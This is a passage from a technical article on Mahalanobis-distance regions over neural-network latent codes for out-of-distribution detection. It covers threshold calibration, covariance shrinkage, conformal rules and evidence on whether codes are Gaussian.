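For the examples used in the fit, an average squared distance near $k$ is not evidence that the task is Gaussian, even though the law predicts it. That average is always $k(n-1)/n$, whatever the shape of the cloud, which gives 63.98 for 4,000 prompts and 64 coordinates. The spread of the distances and their largest values can be evidence. Chaudhry takes the 95th percentile of the measured distances instead of relying on the law, and the result may differ from the law's 9.15 because real coordinates are not exactly Gaussian. New points from the task also tend to lie slightly farther out than the law predicts, because $m$ and $S$ are estimates.

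### An ellipse on a two-axis plot

Researchers often draw a region as an ellipse on a scatter plot. On a plot of two of the 64 coordinates, they could mean at least two ellipses of very different sizes.

One is the 95 percent ellipse for the two plotted coordinates alone. The analyst fits a Gaussian to those two columns of the table and draws the boundary at 2.45. The other is the shadow of the 64-dimensional region, meaning all the positions on the plot that some point in the region can occupy. After whitening, the region is a ball of radius 9.15, and the shadow of a ball on a flat page is a disc of the same radius. For any two original coordinates, with means $m_{ab}$ and a two-by-two covariance matrix $S_{ab}$, the shadow is

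$$(u-m_{ab})^\top S_{ab}^{-1}(u-m_{ab}) \le 9.15^2 .$$

This holds because the distance in two coordinates never exceeds the distance in all 64, and equals it for some choice of the other 62. The shadow has a radius of 9.15, measured in standard deviations of the plotted coordinates. It is 3.7 times as wide as the two-dimensional ellipse and has 14 times its area.

Almost every point of a Gaussian task falls inside the shadow, even though 5 percent of them are out-of-region. A point from another task can also fall well inside the shadow while being far away along the coordinates that aren't plotted. From the plot alone, we can be certain that a point is out-of-region only if it falls outside the shadow.

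The small ellipse can exclude points that are in the region and include points that are outside it. A point whose plotted coordinates put it 3 units from the mean is outside the small ellipse. If the other 62 directions contribute a typical 62 to its squared distance, the total is $9 + 62 = 71$, below the limit of 83.7, so the point is in the region. A point at the center of the plot is outside the region if the other directions contribute 90.

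Some networks, including Chaudhry's, keep each coordinate between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. The region's shadow on a coordinate's axis is 18.3 standard deviations wide. If the coordinate's standard deviation is greater than 0.11, the shadow is wider than this range, so part of the region lies outside what the network can produce.

Chaudhry's t-SNE plot also has an ellipse around the instruction prompts, but none of this geometry applies to it because t-SNE axes are not linear combinations of the coordinates. Chaudhry provides a histogram of the distances with a line at the threshold, which avoids the problem.

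### Movement along the discarded dimensions

The distance $d$ depends only on the latent coordinates $z$, so changes that leave $z$ the same do not affect it. PCA computes $z = V_k^\top(x-\mu)$ from a latent code $x$, so adding any vector perpendicular to the kept directions to $x$ leaves $z$ unchanged. If PCA keeps 64 of 4,096 dimensions, a code can move any distance along the other 4,032 without changing $d$. A learned bottleneck has the same limitation, except that the sets of codes with identical coordinates may be curved.

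A common remedy is to measure what the reduction removed. The analyst maps the coordinates back into the full space and computes the squared distance between the original code and this reconstruction:

$$e(x) = \big\| (x-\mu) - V_k V_k^\top (x-\mu) \big\|^2 .$$

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes this reconstruction error as the energy of the part of the code perpendicular to the kept subspace. An input can then fail either because its coordinates are unusual or because they describe its code badly.

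The reconstruction error depends on which examples are used to fit the PCA. In the plane example from the previous section, the two tasks have means of +1 and −1 on the axis that PCA discards. If PCA is fitted to both tasks, the line it keeps runs midway between them. Both tasks then have an average reconstruction error of 1.1, so the error doesn't separate them. If PCA is fitted only to the task at +1, the average error is 0.1 for that task and 4.1 for the other.

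### Combining the two checks

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, combined reconstruction error with Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a bottleneck and then try to rebuild it. Unfamiliar images were supposed to produce large reconstruction errors, but the networks rebuilt some of them accurately. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros rebuilt certain other digits more accurately than it rebuilt at least 48 percent of new zeros. The researchers' explanation was that such images lie near the surface of images the autoencoder can reproduce, but far from the training examples. A distance between latent coordinates can detect this separation, while reconstruction error cannot.

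Their score for an image $x$ was

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \alpha\, d(E(x)) + \beta\, \ell\big(x, D(E(x))\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $\ell$ the reconstruction error. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were one over the standard deviation of each measure on separate validation images, so that neither would dominate. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, the researchers trained autoencoders with ten bottleneck sizes, from 2 to 798, and treated the other nine digits as outsiders.

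At the bottleneck size that worked best for reconstruction error, adding the distance lowered the FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 8, it fell from 99.8 to 62.5 percent, and for the digit 3 from 72.3 to 41.3 percent. It rose slightly for the digit 1, from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, and sharply for the digit 5, from 27.2 to 65.6 percent. The bottleneck for the digit 5 had only two numbers. With 32, the combined score had an FPR95 of 20.2 percent, but choosing that size required results for the outsiders themselves. Very wide bottlenecks were also risky. At the widest, adding the distance raised the FPR95 for the digit 0 from 50.0 to 72.6 percent.

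The study is good evidence that adding a Mahalanobis distance can improve a reconstruction check, at least for small images. Its tables compare the combined score only with reconstruction error, so they don't show how much a reconstruction check adds to the distance, which is the relevant question for task regions.

Reconstruction error also treats all discarded directions alike. If the analyst fits PCA to the task itself, the Mahalanobis distance in the full space of $D$ dimensions splits into two parts,

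$$\sum_{j \le k} \frac{\big(v_j^\top(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j} \;+\; \sum_{j=k+1}^{D} \frac{\big(v_j^\top(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

The sum on the left is the region's $d^2$. Reconstruction error is the sum on the right without the division by $\lambda_j$, so larger, ordinary movements can mask a small but very unusual movement in a low-variance direction. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ requires good estimates of many small variances, which are difficult to get from few examples.

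Di Salvo and colleagues weight an autoencoder's residuals by their covariance matrix. They tested the method on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin images. Averaged over five tests, the AUROC was 81.6 percent with plain reconstruction error and 86.0 percent when they weighted the same kind of residual. But a plain PCA residual already reached 85.0 percent, only about one point lower. On the skin images, even the weighted score reached only 59.2 percent.

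A residual check doesn't make the distance inside the subspace redundant either. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, gave each class of an image classifier its own 16-dimensional subspace and computed $d^2$ there, ignoring everything outside it. They added half of this standardized score to the scores of existing detectors, including ViM, which combines the residual outside a shared subspace with the classifier's own outputs. On images similar to the training classes but not from them, ViM's AUROC rose from 77.0 to 79.9 percent, from 72.0 to 77.4 and from 75.3 to 78.9 on three classifiers. The choice of subspace was essential, since with 16 random directions the distance gave no gain over a strong existing Mahalanobis method on such images.

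An operator who uses two separate thresholds instead of one combined score should allow for extra rejections. If each threshold admits 95 percent of the task's inputs, the two together will reject between 5 and 10 percent.

### Do linear layers compute such distances themselves?

Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, proposes that neural networks already compute Mahalanobis distances. A linear unit followed by an absolute value computes $|w^\top x + b|$, and if $w = v/\sqrt{\lambda}$ and $b = -v^\top\mu/\sqrt{\lambda}$, this is the Mahalanobis distance along one axis of a Gaussian. The algebra is correct, but any nonzero weights fit some Gaussian, so it is not evidence that training finds the mean and axes of the real data. In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024), Oursland altered the values of hidden units in small networks trained on MNIST.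 Scaling the values to between 10 and 200 percent of their original size left accuracy unchanged, while shifting them by more than 1 to 3 percent of their range lowered it. This is weak support, because multiplying all the hidden values by the same positive number largely preserves the ranking of the outputs whether or not the values are distances. Oursland also concedes that the tests cannot rule out the usual reading, in which a large value means a strong signal. In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), forcing the output layer to represent distances instead of signal strengths raised accuracy from 56.3 to 96.5 percent with one activation function but lowered it from 96.0 to 92.3 percent with another. Layers designed to compute a distance from a learned center reached about 97.6 percent, which shows that the design works on digits but not that ordinary layers compute distances.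 Oursland acknowledges in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) that the computation is identical whether the values are read as distances or as signal strengths. A task region does not depend on the proposal, since the analyst computes the distances from recorded activations, however the network uses them.

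## Where should the threshold be set, and how many examples does it need?

There are two common ways to choose a region's threshold. A theoretical threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, which gives a squared distance of 83.7 for 64 coordinates. An empirical threshold is a percentile of measured distances.

The theoretical threshold is right only if the coordinates are Gaussian and the mean and covariance matrix are exact. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that activations in image classifiers can be far from Gaussian. The empirical threshold doesn't assume a particular shape, but it works only if the measured distances resemble those of future inputs. Distances measured on the points used to fit the Gaussian often differ from those of future inputs.

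### What the 95 percent controls

A threshold set at the empirical 95th percentile of the task points' Mahalanobis distances excludes 5 percent of those points, whether they form a tight, isolated cloud or are pure noise. The share of points from outside the task that it admits depends on where those points lie, which can't be determined from the task's own points.

In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, for example, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) fitted a Mahalanobis distance to normal sensor readings from a simulated power plant, rather than to activations, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. It flagged 96.6 percent of the readings from accidents. When they made ten sensors drift artificially by up to half a standard deviation, the same threshold flagged only 1.5 percent of those readings, barely above its false alarm rate.

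### Why the fitting points look too close

Each point in the fit pulls the mean toward itself and stretches the covariance matrix in its own direction, and both effects shorten its distance. A new point has no such influence. With $k$ coordinates and $n$ fitting points, the average squared distance of the fitting points is always $k(n-1)/n$, as the previous section noted, because the squared distances add up to a fixed total:

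$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z_i)^2 = \mathrm{tr}\Big(S^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-m)(z_i-m)^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}\big((n-1)\,S^{-1}S\big) = k(n-1) .$$

For a new point from the same Gaussian task, two errors raise the average. The estimated mean is slightly off, which multiplies the squared distance by $1+1/n$. The inverse covariance matrix is also too large, on average by a factor of $(n-1)/(n-k-2)$, because $S$ underestimates the variance in some directions and dividing by a variance that is too small gives a distance that is too large. Together they give

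$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_{\text{new}})^2\big] = \frac{k\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-k-2)} .$$

The squared distances of fitting points follow a scaled beta distribution, as *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) notes. Those of new points follow a scaled F distribution, which *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from a textbook on industrial quality control, uses to set alarm limits. For 64 coordinates, these distributions give the following results.

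| Fitting points | Average squared distance, fitting points | Average squared distance, new points | New points beyond the chi-square limit | New points beyond the fitting points' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 6% | 6% |
| 400 | 63.8 | 76.6 | 30% | 35% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 188.2 | over 99% | over 99% |

Chaudhry's threshold, set from 4,000 fitting points, would exclude about 6 percent of new instruction prompts instead of 5 if the coordinates were Gaussian and training had not already adapted them to the prompts used for fitting. With 400 points, about a third of the task's new inputs fall outside the region, and with 100, nearly all of them do. This problem cannot be detected from the fitting points' own distances. With 100 points, none can have a squared distance above $(n-1)^2/n$, or about 98, while new points average 188.

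An analyst who trusts the Gaussian assumption can replace the chi-square limit with one from the F distribution. The squared threshold then rises from 83.7 to about 103 with 400 fitting points, and to almost 300 with 100 points. This restores the 5 percent exclusion rate, but the larger region also includes more points that don't belong to the task.

Small samples also distort estimates of how unusual a single point is. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* (Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford, 2016) studies this problem for psychologists who compare one patient's test scores with those of a control group. In its simulations, the chi-square calculation usually underestimated the share of the population that was more unusual than the patient, so the patient seemed rarer than they were. The F distribution did not remove the bias and was generally worse.

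The formula for the average shows roughly how many examples a region needs. New points average about 5 percent too far out when $n$ is 21 times $k+2$, which is about 1,390 examples for 64 coordinates and 380 for 16.

### When there are too few examples to invert the covariance matrix

If the number of fitting points $n$ is at most the number of coordinates $k$, the covariance matrix has no inverse, because the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction. With $n = k + 1$, the inverse can exist, but every fitting point has exactly the same squared distance (63.0 for 65 points in 64 dimensions), so a percentile of those distances is meaningless.

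Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a covariance estimate from few examples weakens detection in a language model. They trained RoBERTa to sort chatbot requests by the user's intent, with five examples per intent, and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect requests with other intents. With the same training, the AUROC was 85.0 percent when the covariance matrix came from 60 examples and 98.9 percent when it came from about 30,000. Five examples per intent were therefore enough for the network to separate the unfamiliar requests, and the covariance estimate limited detection. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, even though the latent codes have 768 numbers and 400 examples are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix. The codes therefore probably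 vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions.

Nobody has 30,000 examples of a new task, so the researchers turned to shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

$$S_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{k}\, I .$$

The simpler matrix has the same variance in every direction, equal to the average variance of the coordinates. Shrinkage keeps the directions of the ellipsoid's axes and moves the variance along each axis toward that average. If the average is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a variance of 5 becomes 4.6 and a variance of 0 becomes 0.1. Moving one unit in the direction that had zero variance then adds 10 to the squared distance instead of making it infinite.

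With three broad intents and 15 examples in all, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 71.4 to 94.9 percent. Setting all the correlations to zero raised it to 94.8 percent, so with this few examples the benefit came from avoiding tiny variances. The correlations, which distinguish a Mahalanobis distance from separate limits on each coordinate, contributed almost nothing. With 150 intents, shrinkage raised the AUROC by half a point when there were 750 examples and did not raise it when there were 1,500.

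The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ automatically by minimizing the expected squared error of the whole matrix. In these tests it did about as well as a fixed value of 0.1. It isn't designed to produce a particular exclusion rate, and distances computed with the shrunken matrix no longer follow the chi-square distribution, so the threshold still has to be set using examples left out of the fit. As Ohemeng and Sheldon point out, shrinkage also makes the distance depend on the units of the coordinates, because rescaling one coordinate changes the average variance.

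Another remedy is to pool the covariance across tasks. The analyst computes the within-task scatter matrix $S_W$ from LDA, this time on the latent coordinates, and divides it by $N-K$, where $N$ is the total number of examples and $K$ the number of tasks. Forty examples per task are too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each task in 64 dimensions, but pooling ten such tasks gives 400 examples for estimating one shared matrix. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses this shared matrix as the standard form of the Mahalanobis detector.

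Pooling assumes all tasks have clouds of the same size and tilt. Suppose two tasks with the same number of examples have standard deviations of 1 and 3 on a single coordinate. The pooled standard deviation is 2.24, so a threshold of 1.96 pooled standard deviations, meant to exclude 5 percent of points, lies 4.4 from each mean. It excludes about one in 100,000 points of the narrow task and 14 percent of the broad one. Giving each task its own threshold corrects both rates, but in several dimensions it cannot correct for differences in tilt.

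Reducing the number of dimensions further before the fit also helps. With 400 examples, new points average 20 percent too far out in 64 dimensions but only 5 percent in 16. *ReMaD* (2026) instead leaves the directions with the least variance out of the distance calculation, because dividing by their tiny variances would mostly magnify noise. The region then ignores movement in those directions, as it does after PCA.

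### Reference data with strays

More examples do not help if some belong to another task. Mislabelled prompts inflate the covariance matrix, and the region grows to include inputs like them. In the scikit-learn demonstration *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance*, 25 of 125 points come from a much wider distribution. The main group has a variance of 1 on one coordinate, but the ordinary estimate from all 125 points is 7.5.

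The remedy used in the demonstration is the minimum covariance determinant, which estimates the mean and covariance from a subset of slightly more than half the points, chosen so that its covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and its ellipsoid is therefore the most compact. Here it gives a variance of 1.2. The method can tolerate up to $(n-k-1)/2$ strays, which is 167 out of 400 points in 64 dimensions. But it then uses only about 230 points, and the table above shows how fast the estimates worsen as the number of points falls. *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection* (Etherington, 2021) examines this trade-off between sample size and resistance to strays. A robust fit is most useful when there are many examples and reason to doubt some of them. It can also discard valid but uncommon examples of the task, such as the few prompts written in another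 language.

### The conformal rule

The cleanest way to remove the bias in the fitting distances is to take the threshold from a calibration set, which has to stay out of the PCA or the training of the bottleneck as well as the Gaussian fit. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into error guarantees, then provides an exact rule. For $n_{\text{cal}}$ calibration examples and an error rate $\varepsilon$, sort the calibration distances and take the one with rank

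$$r = \big\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n_{\text{cal}}+1)\big\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 calibration examples and an error rate of 5 percent, $0.95 \times 401 = 380.95$, so the threshold is the 381st smallest distance.

A new input from the task is guaranteed to have at most a 5 percent probability of falling outside the region. If it comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It falls outside the region only if it takes one of the last 20 places, and 20/401 is just under 5 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the same holds for any score that does not depend on the calibration data. The guarantee therefore holds even if the coordinates are not Gaussian and the covariance estimate is poor. But a poor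 fit makes the region large or badly shaped, so more inputs from outside the task fall inside it.

The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets that an analyst might have drawn, and the region an operator actually uses comes from one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the spread: the share of the task inside the region follows a beta distribution with parameters $n_{\text{cal}}+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $\varepsilon(n_{\text{cal}}+1)$ rounded down. For a 5 percent error rate, the middle 95 percent of possible regions exclude

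- between 1.6 and 9.9 percent of the task with 100 calibration examples,
- between 3.1 and 7.3 percent with 400,
- between 3.7 and 6.4 percent with 1,000.

*A Gentle Introduction* suggests about 1,000 examples for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) concludes that with 100 examples, the average result is a poor guide to what one user will get.

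*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops stricter rules for users who need assurance about their own calibration set. For a single threshold, choosing a higher rank is enough. With 400 independent examples, using the 388th smallest distance instead of the 381st gives at least 95 percent confidence that the region built from those examples excludes no more than 5 percent of the task.

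Setting aside 400 of 4,000 prompts to calibrate the threshold barely affects the fit. In 64 dimensions, 100 prompts are too few to fit the region or calibrate the threshold, so the analyst needs shrinkage, pooling or fewer coordinates before a calibration set is useful.

Stray examples from other tasks also affect the threshold, and a robust covariance estimate doesn't remove them from the calibration set. Suppose that 20 of the 400 calibration examples come from another task and lie farther out than all 380 genuine ones. A threshold set at the 381st smallest distance is then the distance to the nearest stray, so the region extends to the other task. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies contaminated calibration sets.

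### When the inputs shift

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. If users start to write longer prompts, or a developer changes the instructions that precede each prompt, new distances may be systematically larger than the calibration distances. The guarantee then no longer holds, and adding more calibration examples from before the change will not restore it.

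The power-plant study shows how badly this can go wrong, although its threshold came from the fitting data rather than a conformal rule. Ohemeng and Sheldon randomly split 302 normal readings into 200 for fitting and 102 for testing, and one test reading raised a false alarm. When they instead fitted the first 200 readings in time and tested the last 102, more than 30 percent of the test readings raised false alarms. About half of the sensor variables had changed detectably between the two periods. The random split probably made the false-alarm rate look too low, since the readings were ten seconds apart and many test readings had close neighbours in the fitting data. One false alarm in 102 is compatible with a true rate from 0.02 to 5.3 percent.

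For a task region, a more realistic check would use prompts from a later month or another group of users. If the threshold excludes a larger share of these prompts, the operator needs new calibration examples. If the network changes, the operator needs to fit the region again. The exclusion rate in live use is harder to interpret because it rises both when the task drifts and when more prompts arrive from outside the task.

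Even without any shift, the guarantee applies to the task as a whole, not to each kind of input within it. If 5 percent of the calibration prompts are very long, a region could exclude all the long prompts and none of the others and still meet its target. For groups that the analyst can identify in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe calibrating a separate threshold for each, which requires a separate calibration set for each group.

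### Several regions at once

A system with many tasks usually treats an input as familiar if it falls inside any region. Suppose that each of ten regions admits 5 percent of outsiders. The system then admits 5 percent if the regions all admit the same outsiders, about 40 percent ($1-0.95^{10}$) if they admit outsiders independently, and 50 percent if no outsider is in two regions. The system is certain to admit no more than 5 percent only if each region admits at most 0.5 percent.

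Talur and colleagues observed this crowding in RoBERTa. When they raised the number of known intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an unfamiliar request to the nearest intent's mean fell by 20 percent. With all 150 intents, the average distance between familiar and unfamiliar requests had fallen by 37 percent. A threshold that worked for a few tasks may therefore admit too many unfamiliar requests after an operator adds more tasks, even though the original regions have not changed.

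Extra regions make the system less likely to reject inputs from its own tasks. An instruction prompt that misses its own region may land in another, so the system rejects fewer than 5 percent of familiar inputs, but it may assign some to the wrong task. If the aim is only to detect unfamiliar inputs, the analyst can find each calibration example's distance to its nearest task and apply the conformal rule once to all these distances. This guarantees the overall exclusion rate for inputs with the same mix of tasks as the calibration set, though the rate may be much higher for some tasks than for others.

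### How the costs should move the percentile

Nothing in the mathematics favours 95 percent over any other figure. A higher percentile excludes fewer of the task's own inputs and admits more outsiders. Let $\pi$ be the share of outsiders among all inputs, $e(t)$ the share of the task that a threshold $t$ excludes, and $a(t)$ the share of outsiders it admits. If a false exclusion costs $c_E$ and a false acceptance costs $c_A$, the average cost per input is

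$$(1-\pi)\,c_E\,e(t) + \pi\, c_A\, a(t) ,$$

and the best threshold is the one that minimizes it.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs don't belong to the task, and thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles admit 10, 20 and 50 of them. The table shows the total penalty, counting each false exclusion as 1.

| Percentile | False exclusions | False acceptances | Cost if a false acceptance costs 10 | Cost if it costs 30 | Cost if it costs 100 |
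|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 990 | 10 | 1,090 | 1,290 | 1,990 |
| 95th | 495 | 20 | 695 | 1,095 | 2,495 |
| 99th | 99 | 50 | 599 | 1,599 | 5,099 |

The best threshold drops from the 99th percentile to the 95th and then to the 90th as false acceptances become more harmful. If an excluded prompt goes to the original model without an adapter, a false exclusion does little harm and a tight region makes sense. If a human reviews every exclusion, false exclusions are a much bigger problem. At the 95th percentile in this example, 495 of the 575 excluded inputs belong to the task, so reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

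To use this calculation, an operator needs to estimate $a(t)$ from a sample of actual outsiders, and the estimate will hold only for outsiders like those in the sample. For the summarization model that Hofmann and colleagues tested, the best percentile would depend on whether the operator expected chat dialogues, which were easy to exclude, or articles from other news outlets, which were not.

Higher percentiles also need more calibration examples. Under the conformal rule, a 5 percent error rate requires at least 19 examples, a 1 percent rate at least 99, and a 0.1 percent rate at least 999. With fewer, the required rank is greater than the number of calibration distances, and only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee.

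## Are real latent codes close enough to Gaussian?

Real latent codes are often not close enough to Gaussian, though how much this harms detection depends on which inputs from outside the task must be excluded. A conformal threshold still keeps the exclusion rate for the task's own examples on target, but an ellipsoid fitted to non-Gaussian codes includes space where the task has no examples, and outside inputs can land there. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, with classes standing in for tasks.

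### Where the assumption came from

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images. They took the hidden state just before a trained classifier's output layer, fitted one Gaussian per class with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and scored each image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean.

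Their argument for Gaussians starts from the classifier. If class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data, then the log probability of class $c$ given a code $z$ is

$$\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c ,$$

plus a term that is the same for every class. This expression is linear in $z$, like the scores that a standard (softmax) output layer computes. Gaussian codes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a standard classifier. The reverse does not follow, and Lee and colleagues write only that the codes "might" be Gaussian. The term common to all classes contains $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is what makes the distance grow for a code far from every class. A classifier can be accurate whatever this term is, so its accuracy is no evidence for the part of the model that detection needs.

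As support, they reported that choosing the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the softmax layer, and that ten classes formed separate groups in a t-SNE plot. Both results show how well the classes separate, not what shape each class has.

The method worked well with two additions. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the plain distance detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9 percent and an FPR95 of 45.5 percent. Nudging each image slightly toward its nearest class and combining distances from several layers improved these to 99.1 and 3.6 percent. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since switched to using only the layer before the outputs. More recent versions of the distance rescale the codes or subtract a background distance.

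### Why a badly fitting model can still detect outsiders

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, considered it implausible that all classes share one covariance. A softmax layer compares codes mainly by direction, so each class's codes tend to spread out from the origin in their own direction, which gives the classes different covariances. In a network trained on handwritten digits, with only two numbers per code, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than ordinary distance at detecting pictures of clothing (AUROC of 80.8 percent versus 82.9 percent).

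With 512 numbers per code, the result was different. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a CIFAR-10 network, subtracted each image's class mean and split the squared distance into contributions from the principal components. The leading nine components held almost all the variance. A simple classifier using only nine components was 94.1 percent accurate, while one using the other 503 was 20.5 percent accurate. For detecting house numbers, the pattern reversed:

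| Score | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, components 1 to 9 | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, components 10 to 512 | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all components | 93.9% |
| One Gaussian for all classes together | 93.9% |

The house-number images varied more than the training images, even in directions where the training images hardly varied. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so a small excess where the variance is tiny becomes a large distance. Modeling the classes added almost nothing, since a single Gaussian that ignored them did just as well.

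An analyst who defines task regions using only the leading latent components may therefore keep everything that distinguishes the known tasks but discard what would have revealed an input that belongs to none of them. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that the Mahalanobis distance worked poorly on some networks trained by other methods, so one cannot count on good detection when the Gaussian fit is bad.

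### Code lengths in 44 image classifiers

Müller and Hein examined 44 classifiers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They began with two strong ones, SwinV2-B, which classified 87.1 percent of ImageNet images correctly, and a vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg, which classified 84.5 percent correctly. The outsiders were photographs from NINCO, a collection whose creators had removed any image that showed an ImageNet object. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B was much worse at detecting outsiders despite its higher accuracy, with an FPR95 of 58.2 percent compared with 31.3 percent for the augreg model.

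The difference showed up in the norms of the codes, meaning their lengths as vectors. If codes follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their squared lengths have

$$\text{mean } \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2, \qquad \text{variance } 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)+4\,\mu^\top\Sigma\mu .$$

If Gaussian codes have 1,024 dimensions, a variance of 1 in every direction and a mean vector of length 32, their lengths average about 45.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Müller and Hein sampled codes from Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's codes, and the sampled lengths hardly varied within each class. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. For the augreg model, the real lengths roughly matched those expected from its fitted Gaussians.

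They also made quantile plots. They subtracted each code's class mean, projected the result onto one direction, sorted the values and plotted them against the values expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data would give a straight line. The plots for SwinV2-B and another model, DeiT3, bent sharply away from that line at the ends, while the augreg model's plot stayed close to it.

A third measurement tested the shared covariance by comparing each class's variance with the shared variance in random directions after whitening. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg model, which correspond to typical differences of about 51 and 22 percent.

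Training details affect these results. The augreg2 model came from the same pretrained network as the augreg model but had different settings in its final stage of training. It was slightly more accurate, at 85.1 percent, but the lengths of its codes varied widely and its FPR95 on NINCO was 69.8 percent. Finding Gaussian codes in one version of a network therefore doesn't show that another version has them.

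### Why short codes slip inside

For most models, short codes received small distances whether or not they came from ImageNet. Müller and Hein showed this by rescaling SwinV2-B's codes for NINCO images, which are not from ImageNet, while leaving the ImageNet codes unchanged. The detector rejected every NINCO code when they doubled the lengths and accepted every one when they halved them. It also accepted a code of all zeros.

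Suppose, for example, that along one direction, class A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while class B has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. With equal numbers of examples, the shared standard deviation is 3.55. A code at zero is 4 standard deviations from class A's mean when measured with class A's own standard deviation, but only 0.56 when measured with the shared one. The long, widely scattered codes of class B make the region around class A far too large.

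The same thing can happen to task regions if an analyst pools the covariance across tasks. Using a separate covariance matrix for each task avoids this, unless the codes within a task vary so much in length that they stretch that task's ellipsoid toward the origin.

Plain images are the most likely to be wrongly accepted, because an all-black or single-colour image produces small activations and thus a short code. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of artificial image that should be easy to reject, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10 percent of its images. The detector failed on 10 kinds with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a model based on CLIP, which learned from images and captions. Rejecting short codes would not solve the problem, because natural photographs from outside ImageNet often had longer codes than ImageNet's own.

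### Dividing each code by its length

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, which they call Mahalanobis++, replaces every code $x$ with

$$\hat x = \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

before estimating the means and covariance matrix, and does the same to each new input. Only the direction of the code then counts. For SwinV2-B, the quantile plots became straighter, the average squared difference in variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2 to 31.3 percent. None of the 17 kinds of artificial image now caused a failure, for SwinV2-B or for the CLIP model.

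Dividing each latent code by its length lowered the average FPR95 over five collections of outside images for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions used the augreg recipe, so their lengths were already well behaved. On NINCO, the augreg model's FPR95 rose from 31.3 to 35.7 percent. The third exception was an ordinary ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Its FPR95 improved from 75.5 to 65.4 percent on outside images similar to ImageNet classes but worsened from 32.2 to 43.0 percent on very different ones. Length can evidently contain useful information, which is lost when the codes are divided by it.

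In the five-step procedure, an analyst should divide each code by its length before reducing the dimensionality. The analyst should first check whether length helps to distinguish the tasks, because tasks whose codes differ only in length become indistinguishable after the division. Averaging over tokens also affects length, since an average is shorter when the hidden states point in many different directions. Müller and Hein tested only image classifiers, so it is uncertain how much the division would help with averaged codes from a language model.

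### Distance relative to a background

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, changed the comparison instead of the codes. Their relative Mahalanobis distance for class or task $k$ is

$$r_k(z) = d_k(z)^2 - d_0(z)^2 ,$$

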